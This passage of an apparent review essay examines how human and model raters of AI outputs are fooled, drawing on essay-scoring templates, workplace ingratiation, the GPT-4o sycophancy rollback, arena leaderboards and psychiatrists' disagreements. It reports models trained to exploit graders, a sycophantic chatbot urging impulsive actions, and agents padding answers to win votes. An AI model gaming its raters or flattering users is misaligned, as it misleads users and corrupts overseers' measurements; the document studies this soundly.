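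To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please a known party, and in most tests the method identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its tests. On one coding style, this model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

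These results come from a single training run with automated graders, and almost all of the tests involved code. They don't establish that a finished chatbot adapts to human raters in the same way. But they suggest that a rater may correctly mark an output as honest even though the model would have been dishonest under a different grader. More rater training wouldn't reveal this, because the score is already right. The developer would need to compare how the model behaves when it has different information about what earns reward.

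### Raters who trained on an earlier model

None of these experiments trained people on one model's outputs and then tested them on the next model's. Wen and colleagues came closest, since the same screened raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF and did worse on the post-RLHF outputs. But the ten practice items served mainly to teach raters the interface and screen them, and no comparison group received fuller training, so the study can't show whether frame-of-reference training would have helped the raters judge the post-RLHF outputs.

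Wang's judges did not change during training, so they could not tire, forget the rubric or become more lenient. They still accepted more wrong answers, because the answers had changed. A developer could check raters for drift by mixing in outputs from an earlier model, as some school-testing programmes do with old essays, but raters could pass that check perfectly while missing most of the new model's errors.

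Overall accuracy can also hide a rise in the false positive rate. Suppose raters accept 90% of correct outputs. With the old model, half of the outputs are correct and raters accept 40% of the wrong ones, so 75% of their verdicts are right. With the new model, 80% of the outputs are correct and raters accept 65% of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 79%. A developer should therefore track the false positive rate separately, using recent outputs that experts have found to be wrong.

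It is safest to assume that a rater's qualification applies only to the model whose outputs were in the test. Developers could measure how quickly a qualification goes out of date by training one group of raters on the old model's outputs and another on the new model's, then having both groups label the same new outputs. If the second group did no better, new practice cases alone would not be enough, and raters might need more time, better tools or more expertise.

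### From model judges to people

The results with model judges apply most directly to reward models, which can stay the same while they score thousands of new answers, much as Wang's judges did. A developer can expect reward models to fail in similar ways even if the people who labeled their training data would have spotted the bad outputs immediately.

There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to people. Zhou's and Wang's judges were marking grade-school mathematics, which most adults could check by hand, and Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without writing out any working. People also differ from one another, so an output that fools one rater may not fool the next, whereas a fixed judge has the same weakness every time. People can also notice a strange pattern and report it. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and saw what their reference judge had missed, and the raters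 in Palermo's programme could send an odd response to their team leader.

These advantages shrink when the rater has no practical way to check the work. With three minutes to read a long passage, Wen and colleagues' readers accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, at rates not far from those of some of Zhou's judges. A developer can use model judges to look for likely failures cheaply, then give people samples of the outputs to see how many they accept in the time they would really have.

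## Field evidence of people and models adapting to their raters

In the experiments with model judges, researchers deliberately trained models against a scorer. Test takers and employees have been adapting to their raters since long before language models existed. If they adapt in much the same way as an optimized model, trained raters have already faced a version of this problem, and how well they have handled it bears on how well they could judge model outputs.

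### Memorized essays

People take the Pearson Test of English to qualify for jobs, university places and residency. Someone who writes English poorly can memorize a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reprints one from the web that has more than 200 words and four blanks, and begins with "a colossal upsurge" in the number of people who believe something. A large pool of test questions makes it impractical to memorize a finished essay for each one, but one template fits most of them. Influencers, forums and test-preparation companies promote templates as a sure way to get a high score.

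Raters have trouble recognizing a template from a single essay. Samant and colleagues, most of whom work for Pearson, report that raters often give the test taker the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template. They recognize it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times, when they have already scored the earlier essays. In one exercise, two readers independently decided whether each of 4,000 responses contained templated language. They agreed on 77%, but each reader flagged about 71% of the responses, so they would have agreed on 59% by chance.

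Pearson therefore built a detector that compares each response with a list of known templates and with the question, and measures how much of the text matches neither. On 106 test responses, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Pearson would rather miss some templates than penalize an honest writer.

After the first version of the detector went into use, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues read recent responses and social media and found new templates in circulation and influencers telling followers that the algorithm had changed, which suggests that test takers had switched templates rather than given them up. Each new version of the detector raised the detection rate, which then declined again. Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how fast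 test takers adapted.

Some of the adaptation was an improvement. Online videos increasingly tell test takers to address the question, put more than one word in each gap and avoid mistakes in what they add. Test takers who follow this advice have to use some of the skill the test is supposed to measure.

It is less clear that stock phrases ever fooled trained examiners. Wray and Pegg (2009), in *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores*, analysed 233 essays that Chinese candidates wrote for IELTS, another English test. They separated text copied from the question, text with errors, correct but generic text that would fit almost any essay, and correct text specific to the topic. Higher-scoring essays had fewer errors and more topic-specific text. The amount of generic text was similar at every score level, except at one test centre. If examiners had been rewarding memorized phrases,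 high-scoring essays should have contained more of them. Some weak writers may still have gained from memorizing, since no one knows what they would have scored without it.

In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) reached a similar result with GRE essays. They studied shell language, the stock phrasing that holds an essay together whatever its topic. They checked their detection software on more than 200,000 essays, then used it to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, but the new scores were lower, so the first raters had been somewhat lenient.

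Stock phrases are a legitimate part of writing. Wray and Pegg point out that native speakers also memorize useful phrases for essays, and that it would be unfair to penalize only learners for doing so. A rater can't treat every familiar phrase as a trick, whether a student or a model wrote it.

Testing companies look for essays copied whole by comparing test takers' responses with one another, which a single rater who sees a well-written essay once cannot do. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for the TOEFL, ETS's English test, that measures how similar responses are and passes suspicious ones to human experts. Fauss (2026) describes a version for spoken answers.

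### Writers who set out to fool a program

In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS researchers tested how far its essay-scoring program, e-rater, could be trusted as the only scorer. They invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to submit essays that they thought e-rater would score too high or too low. Human readers scored the same essays. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) summarizes the method and results in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, its 2013 position statement against machine scoring.

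On essays written to make e-rater fail, its score was within one point of a human reader's 65% of the time, while two human readers came that close 92% of the time. The 65% therefore doesn't describe e-rater's performance on ordinary essays. Its scores were more often too high than too low. It gave its top score of 6 to some essays that people scored very low. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but agreed with it instead of analysing it as instructed. Essays with subtle transitions or many literary allusions tended to score too low.

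ETS used the results to change e-rater. Later versions flagged essays with this kind of repetition and sent them straight to human raters, according to a follow-up chapter by Powers and colleagues (2014).

Other people kept finding weaknesses. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote in four weeks, meeting weekly. Given one to three words, it generated grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a paid practice site for the GRE, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit.

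ETS researchers responded with a way to flag such essays. Perelman objects that this solves the wrong problem, because test takers can't run the essay-generating program during an exam but can memorize long words and learn to pad their sentences. An earlier ETS study found only a modest gain from substituting longer, rarer words, but it changed just 5% of the words in each essay. Neither result shows how much an ordinary student could gain by padding an essay under exam conditions.

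Memorized passages provide the better evidence from real exams. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that, on average, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. As one possible explanation, they suggest that coaching schools there have students memorize large chunks of text. A human rater who recognizes such a passage may mark it down as partly off topic, but its correct grammar and structure raise the e-rater score.

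Results like these may make human raters look harder to fool than they are. The writers in the ETS study were trying to fool e-rater, not the human readers. The readers gave the trick essays low scores, which shows that a trick that works on one scorer may fail on another, as Wang found with some pairs of model judges. But the study didn't test the readers on essays written to fool them.

### Employees who please the boss

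Employees try to influence the people who rate them. Psychologists call this impression management and distinguish self-promotion from ingratiation, which means pleasing the other person, for example by flattering them, doing them favours or agreeing with their opinions. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined 42 results from 18 articles. The table gives the average correlation between how much people used each approach and the ratings they received. The figures in brackets are corrected for unreliable measurement.

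| Approach | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting oneself | 0.17 (0.24) | 0.11 (0.18) |
| Pleasing the other person | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.23 (0.25) |

All of these correlations were statistically significant except the one between self-promotion and job performance. Peck and Levashina suggest that self-promotion adds little because supervisors already know how competent an employee is, while being likeable still helps.

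A correlation of 0.23 means pleasing the supervisor accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance ratings. If both measures follow bell curves, the more ingratiating of two randomly chosen employees gets the higher rating about 57% of the time. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* also found a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects depended partly on how transparent the attempt was.

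Peck and Levashina's estimate is less well supported than a sample of 4,113 people would normally make it, because it combines only four results and about 3,700 of the people came from one of them. In the other three, the ratings came from the supervisor whom the employee was trying to please, and the correlation averaged 0.15 before correction and 0.28 after it. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the higher rating is undeserved, since an employee who gets on well with people may do a better job. Peck and Levashina leave open whether impression management contaminates a rating or reflects something the job requires.

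In their interview results, the corrected correlation between impression management and the rating was 0.27 when the interviewer also gave the rating, and 0.11, which is not clearly different from zero, when an observer did. Chatbot users who rate answers to their own questions are in the interviewer's position, because any flattery is directed at them. A hired rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question is more like the observer. Such raters might therefore be less susceptible to flattery than users, but interview ratings are only indirect evidence for this.

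### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

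OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model generally did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward agreement in the ratings used for training, they will probably reward it in these trials too.

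Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, and who talked with each new model before release. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

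The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block one, even when user trials looked good.

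This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and published no results from training the same model without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The account is stronger evidence about the decision to launch, since OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it then ignored.

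### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also gain from raters' errors without training on their ratings. Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

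The optimizer's curse then inflates the published score. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A test taker who sits an exam several times and reports only the best result benefits in the same way.

Singh and colleagues also found that access to data from the arena helps a developer train for it. Even limited additional data could produce relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions. They describe this as overfitting to the arena's particular dynamics rather than improving general quality. Much as with coached essays, familiarity with the test can raise a score more than it raises the ability being tested.

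### Models that learned from votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field record of models adapting to voters. In autumn 2026, the researchers gave ten AI agents the same base model and six days to turn it into an assistant. Visitors to a research conference and a website then put questions to two models at a time and voted for the better answer before learning the models' names. The researchers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks.

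The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters also tended to favour answers with more list items and bold text.

Huang and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of ratings that control for style. To the Bradley–Terry formula, where d is now the difference between two models' ratings, they added a term, s, for differences in length, lists, headers and bold text:

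chance that A wins = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + s))).

The calculation estimates style effects and model ratings together from the same votes, so a model gets less credit for wins that its formatting would predict. This control reduced the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The top model's expected share of votes against the bottom one fell from about 89% to 77%.

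Rater error doesn't account for all of the missing 157 points. The lowest-rated model's median answer was only 61 tokens long, and voters may have been right to want more. A good explanation may also need a list. Style control removes credit for both useful detail and padding, and votes alone can't separate the two.

The mathematics results need similar care. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between votes and scores was 0.10 on AIME 2026 and −0.30 on HMMT, two sets of competition problems. With so few models, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth in votes, but its long reasoning sometimes left no room for an answer. Also, only about 12% of visitors' questions were about mathematics, so voters may have been judging other abilities.

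Each agent then received a record of its own model's 213 to 276 comparisons and had three more days to improve the model. The record showed the questions, both models' answers and the vote for each comparison, but didn't comment on any patterns. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and model versions. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

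The lowest-rated model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating went from 207 points below that of a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 points below. But another model gained 98 points relative to the reference without changing the length of its answers, and the top-rated model kept its place after shortening its answers considerably. Agents also used the votes to find real faults, such as incomplete answers and unnecessary refusals.

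Eight of the ten models gained on the reference model, but changes in their ratings were unrelated to changes in their benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had extra time and computing power. One model became much more willing to help with harmful requests while its rating rose. Its agent hadn't trained it on the votes, so this is not evidence that voters rewarded harmful answers.

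### A difference of degree, with one exception

Test takers and employees optimize against their raters, as models do, and employees who try to please a supervisor get somewhat better ratings. People and models can still differ in how fast and how far they adapt.

| | Coached test takers | Employees | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Few per person, many across a coaching network | Constant contact, few formal ratings | Many scored outputs per round of training |
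| Feedback per attempt | Usually a score | A manager's reactions and comments | A vote, a thumb or a reward model's score |
| Spread | Each person has to learn the trick | Mostly one employee and one manager | One update affects every conversation |
| Who can spot it | Raters who see repeats, or software that compares essays | The manager, if the attempt is transparent | People who compare versions or read many outputs |

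Models usually get many more attempts than a person does, but coaching networks narrow the gap by pooling what thousands of test takers learn. People try different templates, share the ones that seem to work and replace those that stop working. Models also don't always need many attempts. If an agent in *RSI Arena* had 213 comparisons and the usual share of them produced a winner, it had about 166 clear votes. A 72% win rate for the longer answer would then be more than five standard errors above an even split, so the agent could detect the preference for longer answers from a single batch.

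Feedback on a single attempt is often less informative for a model than for a person. A thumbs-up doesn't show which sentence the user liked, whereas an employee can watch a manager's face during a conversation. Developers compensate by training a reward model to imitate raters. Test takers rarely have such an imitation of their examiner, although Perelman found something close to it in a practice site that anyone could pay to use.

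The larger difference is how adaptation spreads. A template helps only people who have found it, memorized it and filled in the gaps competently. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model's new behavior reached its users within two days without their having to learn anything. Central control also makes the problem easier to undo. Pearson can't make test takers unlearn a template, but OpenAI restored the old model in about a day.

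This difference affects whether raters can notice the adaptation. Pearson's raters learn to recognize a template because the same wording keeps appearing in essays by supposedly different people. If all of a model's answers share a habit, a rater who sees only that model may think the habit is normal. To notice it, the rater would need to compare them with answers from an earlier version or another model. Arena voters do compare two models, but both may have learned to please voters in the same way, and each voter sees only a small sample. The developer has all the outputs and every earlier version, so it can look for such habits much more easily than its raters can.

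Models differ from people in degree in how many attempts they make and how much feedback they get. But a developer can change all of a model's outputs at once, which no group of coached students can do. Raters' experience with coached essays is therefore still relevant, but it depends partly on having work that was less coached for comparison.

The field cases show how strong the pressure on raters can be, but not whether training would help them resist it. The arena voters and ChatGPT users had no training as raters. In the IELTS and GRE studies, trained examiners seem to have given little credit for stock phrases, which is encouraging, but the test-takers had nothing like a reward model to practise on. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that users didn't object to, but they differed from users in much more than training. Saved arena comparisons would be good material for the missing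 experiment comparing trained and untrained raters, especially if they included some where experts have established that the shorter answer is better.

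## Reliability studies where trained raters disagree about what is good

Raters of model outputs often disagree because they want different things from an answer. People have never settled what counts as a good essay or good job performance either. Whether rater training carries over to model outputs therefore depends partly on how schools and employers dealt with such disagreement, and on whether an AI developer can do the same.

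### Essays and managers without a common standard

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The ETS researchers let them give any of nine grades and set no common rubric, to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

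Those figures make the readers look more divided than they were, since one eccentric reader can add a grade. A grade that only 5% of readers would give a paper has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 53 readers. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better measure, and it is still low. If the grades follow bell curves, two readers with that correlation will put a random pair of papers in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

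Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' tastes. In the rest, they found a good deal of agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. An earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, and three weak groupings of readers that may have arisen by chance.

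Averaging would have made the 1961 grades much more repeatable. With a typical correlation of 0.31, the average grades of two separate panels of nine readers would correlate at about 0.80. But each average would mix the judgments of the five schools in proportions that depended on which readers the researchers happened to invite.

Appraisals of managers depend on the rater even more. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager rated their own work on three dimensions, as did two bosses, two peers and two subordinates.

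| Source of the variation in ratings | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The ratings were for the managers' development, so the shares may differ in appraisals that decide pay. Jackson and colleagues later analyzed two smaller samples of supervisor ratings and found similar results, with over 27% of the variation due to general performance and over 49% related to raters.

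Only part of the rater's share is error. The share consists of whatever one rater's scores for a manager have in common with each other but not with other people's scores. A generous boss would add to it, but so would a boss who had watched the manager handle a crisis no one else saw. Lance (2008) similarly argues that researchers had treated differences between bosses, peers and subordinates as bias, when these groups may be seeing different parts of the job. Scullen and colleagues found such group differences to be small, but *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes that conclusion.

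### Settling the question with a rubric

Testing organizations wrote rubrics without ever establishing which of the five schools was right about essays. Massachusetts, for example, allows more points for an essay's ideas than for its standard English. A lawyer who cares most about grammar may disagree with this balance, but has to follow it when scoring for the state. Once the rubric is fixed, a score that departs from it is an error, and training can reduce such errors. Diederich's 1966 analytical scale for student essays, which Haswell discusses in *Review Essay*, was also a step toward fixed scoring criteria.

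Experts can agree very closely when the standard and the material are both well prepared. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts carefully rated videotapes that researchers had made of people performing two jobs. Their median agreement was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The researchers justified using the experts' average as the target score by pointing to this agreement, and later experiments on frame-of-reference training used similar target scores.

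Students, teachers and colleges can learn from a rubric what a score stands for. That is enough for most uses of a test, even though a rubric doesn't prove that anyone's idea of good writing is correct. The state also has a recognized right to decide what its own exam measures, and students can read the rubric before they take the exam. An employer has a similar right to define good work in its own office.

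An AI developer can write a rubric just as easily, but its right to decide what counts as a good answer is less clear. A chatbot's answers reach people in many countries who had no say in the standard. They also cover subjects on which the developer has no special knowledge, such as how to respond to someone who is thinking about suicide. Letting experts in the subject set the standard works only if they agree on one.

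### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested whether they do. The researchers invented messages from users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message a heavy drinker says outright that hangovers are ruining work, while in another the user mentions only that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

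Three certified psychiatrists then spent 90 minutes on calibration. They reviewed the rating scales, discussed what the levels meant, scored practice answers and talked over their differences. This is close to frame-of-reference training, except that they compared their scores with one another's rather than with target scores. Each psychiatrist then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The full rubric was on the screen throughout.

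The table gives the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating, measured by the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | Reliability | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
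| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. A developer would need about 42 psychiatrists per answer to reach a reliability of 0.80 on boundaries.

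The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. This distance was 0.60 points for both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, 0.56 for delusions and 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but not large. For scale, two ratings of 4 and one of 3 give a distance of 0.44.

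Interviews after the rating suggested that the three raters had different ideas of what a good answer does. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly satisfied if there was nothing. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer might make the person close the chat and never try again, and remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response." Rater C thought an answer has to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and so wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

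Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects legitimate clinical outlooks, and that more calibration wouldn't resolve it. They worry that a longer session would produce conformity instead of independent professional judgment. They also object to averaging because the result may match no rater's opinion. This can happen on the boundaries factor. If Rater A gives an answer a 4 and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, but neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit the rubric's description of a 3, which is a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive.

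### How much of the disagreement was avoidable

Some of the disagreement on boundaries seems to come from a fault in the rubric. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which supports Rater C's reading. But a 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that doesn't state its role, but also doesn't overstep and refers the user to a doctor, doesn't clearly fit any level.

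The fix is to ask separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help where needed. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both almost every time. They might still disagree about whether a chatbot should keep reminding a distressed person that it is a machine, but they would then be disagreeing openly about policy, without the confusion over what a score of 2 means.

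The harm scores raise another doubt. In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's high scores were the most favourable of the three. Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a sign that Rater C found the answers dangerous as well as inadequate, and they see a consistent outlook in this. Either Rater C thought the answers were safe but poor, or Rater C used the scale backwards, which a supervisor could have quickly corrected.

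The reliability figures also make the psychiatrists seem to disagree more than they did, because reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how much the raters disagree. Suppose rater differences and random error together have a variance of 0.5. If the answers' quality has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.67, but if the answers are all fairly good and the variance is only 0.1, reliability falls to 0.17, even though the raters disagree no more than before. The answers in this study averaged about 4.3 out of 5 on both harm factors, so there was little variation in quality for the psychiatrists to agree about. Developers of capable models will often have the same problem.

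For boundaries, a second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A difference in strictness alone could explain it. If three raters each gave every answer the same score, say 4, 3 and 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though none of them had ranked any answer above another. A statistical correction for strictness can remove a constant gap, and preference labels avoid it because they record only which answer won.

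Real differences probably remain after all these allowances, and other research that the study cites gives reason to expect them. When psychiatrists diagnosed actual patients in trials of the DSM-5, the standard manual of mental disorders, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Clinical judgment also predicts suicide only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists in this study had even less information. They saw a single message and a single reply, and each had to imagine who had sent the message. A longer conversation might have settled some disputes.

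The researchers also deliberately picked three psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical outlook and patients, so their disagreement can't be taken as typical of the profession. All three had trained in the United States. A single 90-minute calibration session is short for eight factors, given that Measurement Incorporated retrained its raters every morning. Because nobody rated the same answer twice, some of the apparent disagreement between psychiatrists could be each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof. It shows that qualified people can still disagree badly after calibration, but not how often they would or how much of the disagreement better calibration would remove.

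The psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's answers when scoring boundaries (0.92 points, against 0.76 for Grok-4's), but most about Grok-4's when scoring empathy. A developer who measures rater agreement on an older model's outputs can't assume it will hold for the next model's.

### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Whether Rater C was wrong about boundaries depends on Rater C's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A rater may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. A rater may also have authority, as a representative of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Each role fits some questions better than others. The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column applies them to rater training.

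| Role | Example | Should raters match a target score? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Yes, the designers' own |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, one that someone has checked |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Not in giving their own opinions |
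| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | No |

Target scores fit the extension role best, because there the designers' opinion is the correct answer by definition and they can overrule any rater who departs from it. A developer can use frame-of-reference training in this role much as a school system does. Coyne thinks the role suits matters of style, where a company has a right to decide how its product talks and others have little claim to a say.

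The designers don't have this authority over facts. If they believe that a dose is safe and a pharmacist knows that it isn't, training raters to match the designers makes the labels worse. The target score has to come from a source that has the correct answer, and the raters should be people who can recognize that answer.

Evidence about a community's views is harder to check, because a rater who finds a lyric offensive isn't mistaken just because most people don't. For this kind of evidence, Coyne therefore advises against both designer-set labels and agreement checks, and would keep the proportion of raters on each side instead of only the majority verdict. A developer could still test raters' accuracy by asking them to predict what share of the public would be offended and comparing their predictions with a survey. Training might well improve those predictions, but predicting the public's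 views is a different task from giving one's own.

Training raters to match a target score defeats the purpose of the authority role. Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. Their authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, and they are no longer such a sample if the developer removes those who disagree with its staff. Training could still cover how the system works and what the question means, as a judge instructs a jury without telling it the verdict.

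OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example of the extension role in practice. It describes how the company made InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after screening them on several measures, including how well they could identify sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Agreement of 75% served as a soft cutoff. The paper acknowledges that the resulting model was aligned partly to the researchers' own preferences.

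The researchers also changed the standard to suit their purposes, as designers may in this role. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same label for the same output could therefore be right at one stage and wrong at the other.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for a separate group who had taken no screening test. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the screening also favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which may have lowered agreement. Both figures are well above the 60% estimated for the essay readers of 1961. The pairs weren't comparable, but this suggests that opinions about chatbot answers needn't be more divided than opinions about essays.

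Raters who follow instructions can also pass on mistakes in those instructions. OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Retraining the raters to match the same standard would have made this worse, because the standard itself needed to change.

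Coyne criticizes the InstructGPT procedure for mixing raters' roles. In the screening test, the researchers asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which treats them as sources of evidence, while the agreement check treats them as extensions of the researchers. The researchers also told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. One rater might apply company policy and another a personal view, so the labels would mix the two standards.

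A developer that mixes roles can also mislead the public. If it claims that ordinary people decided how its model behaves, but chose those people because they agreed with its staff, it keeps control while appearing to share responsibility. Coyne proposes splitting the labelling into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks.

This is a philosophical argument, and Coyne acknowledges that researchers still need to test how instructions affect what raters do. It also leaves some of the conflict in place, because people who disagree about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI may also disagree about whether the company, psychiatrists or the public should decide. Still, the three roles help to explain the low reliability on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues asked three clinicians a question that clinical training can inform but can't settle. A company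 running a crisis line could reasonably answer it for its own service and train psychiatrists to apply the answer. For a general chatbot, patients and their families have at least as good a claim to be heard.

### Labels without a settled preference

Some raters disagree because they have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of research into surveys. People asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative. Others weigh real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the question's wording. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether their labels express preferences before debating how to combine them.

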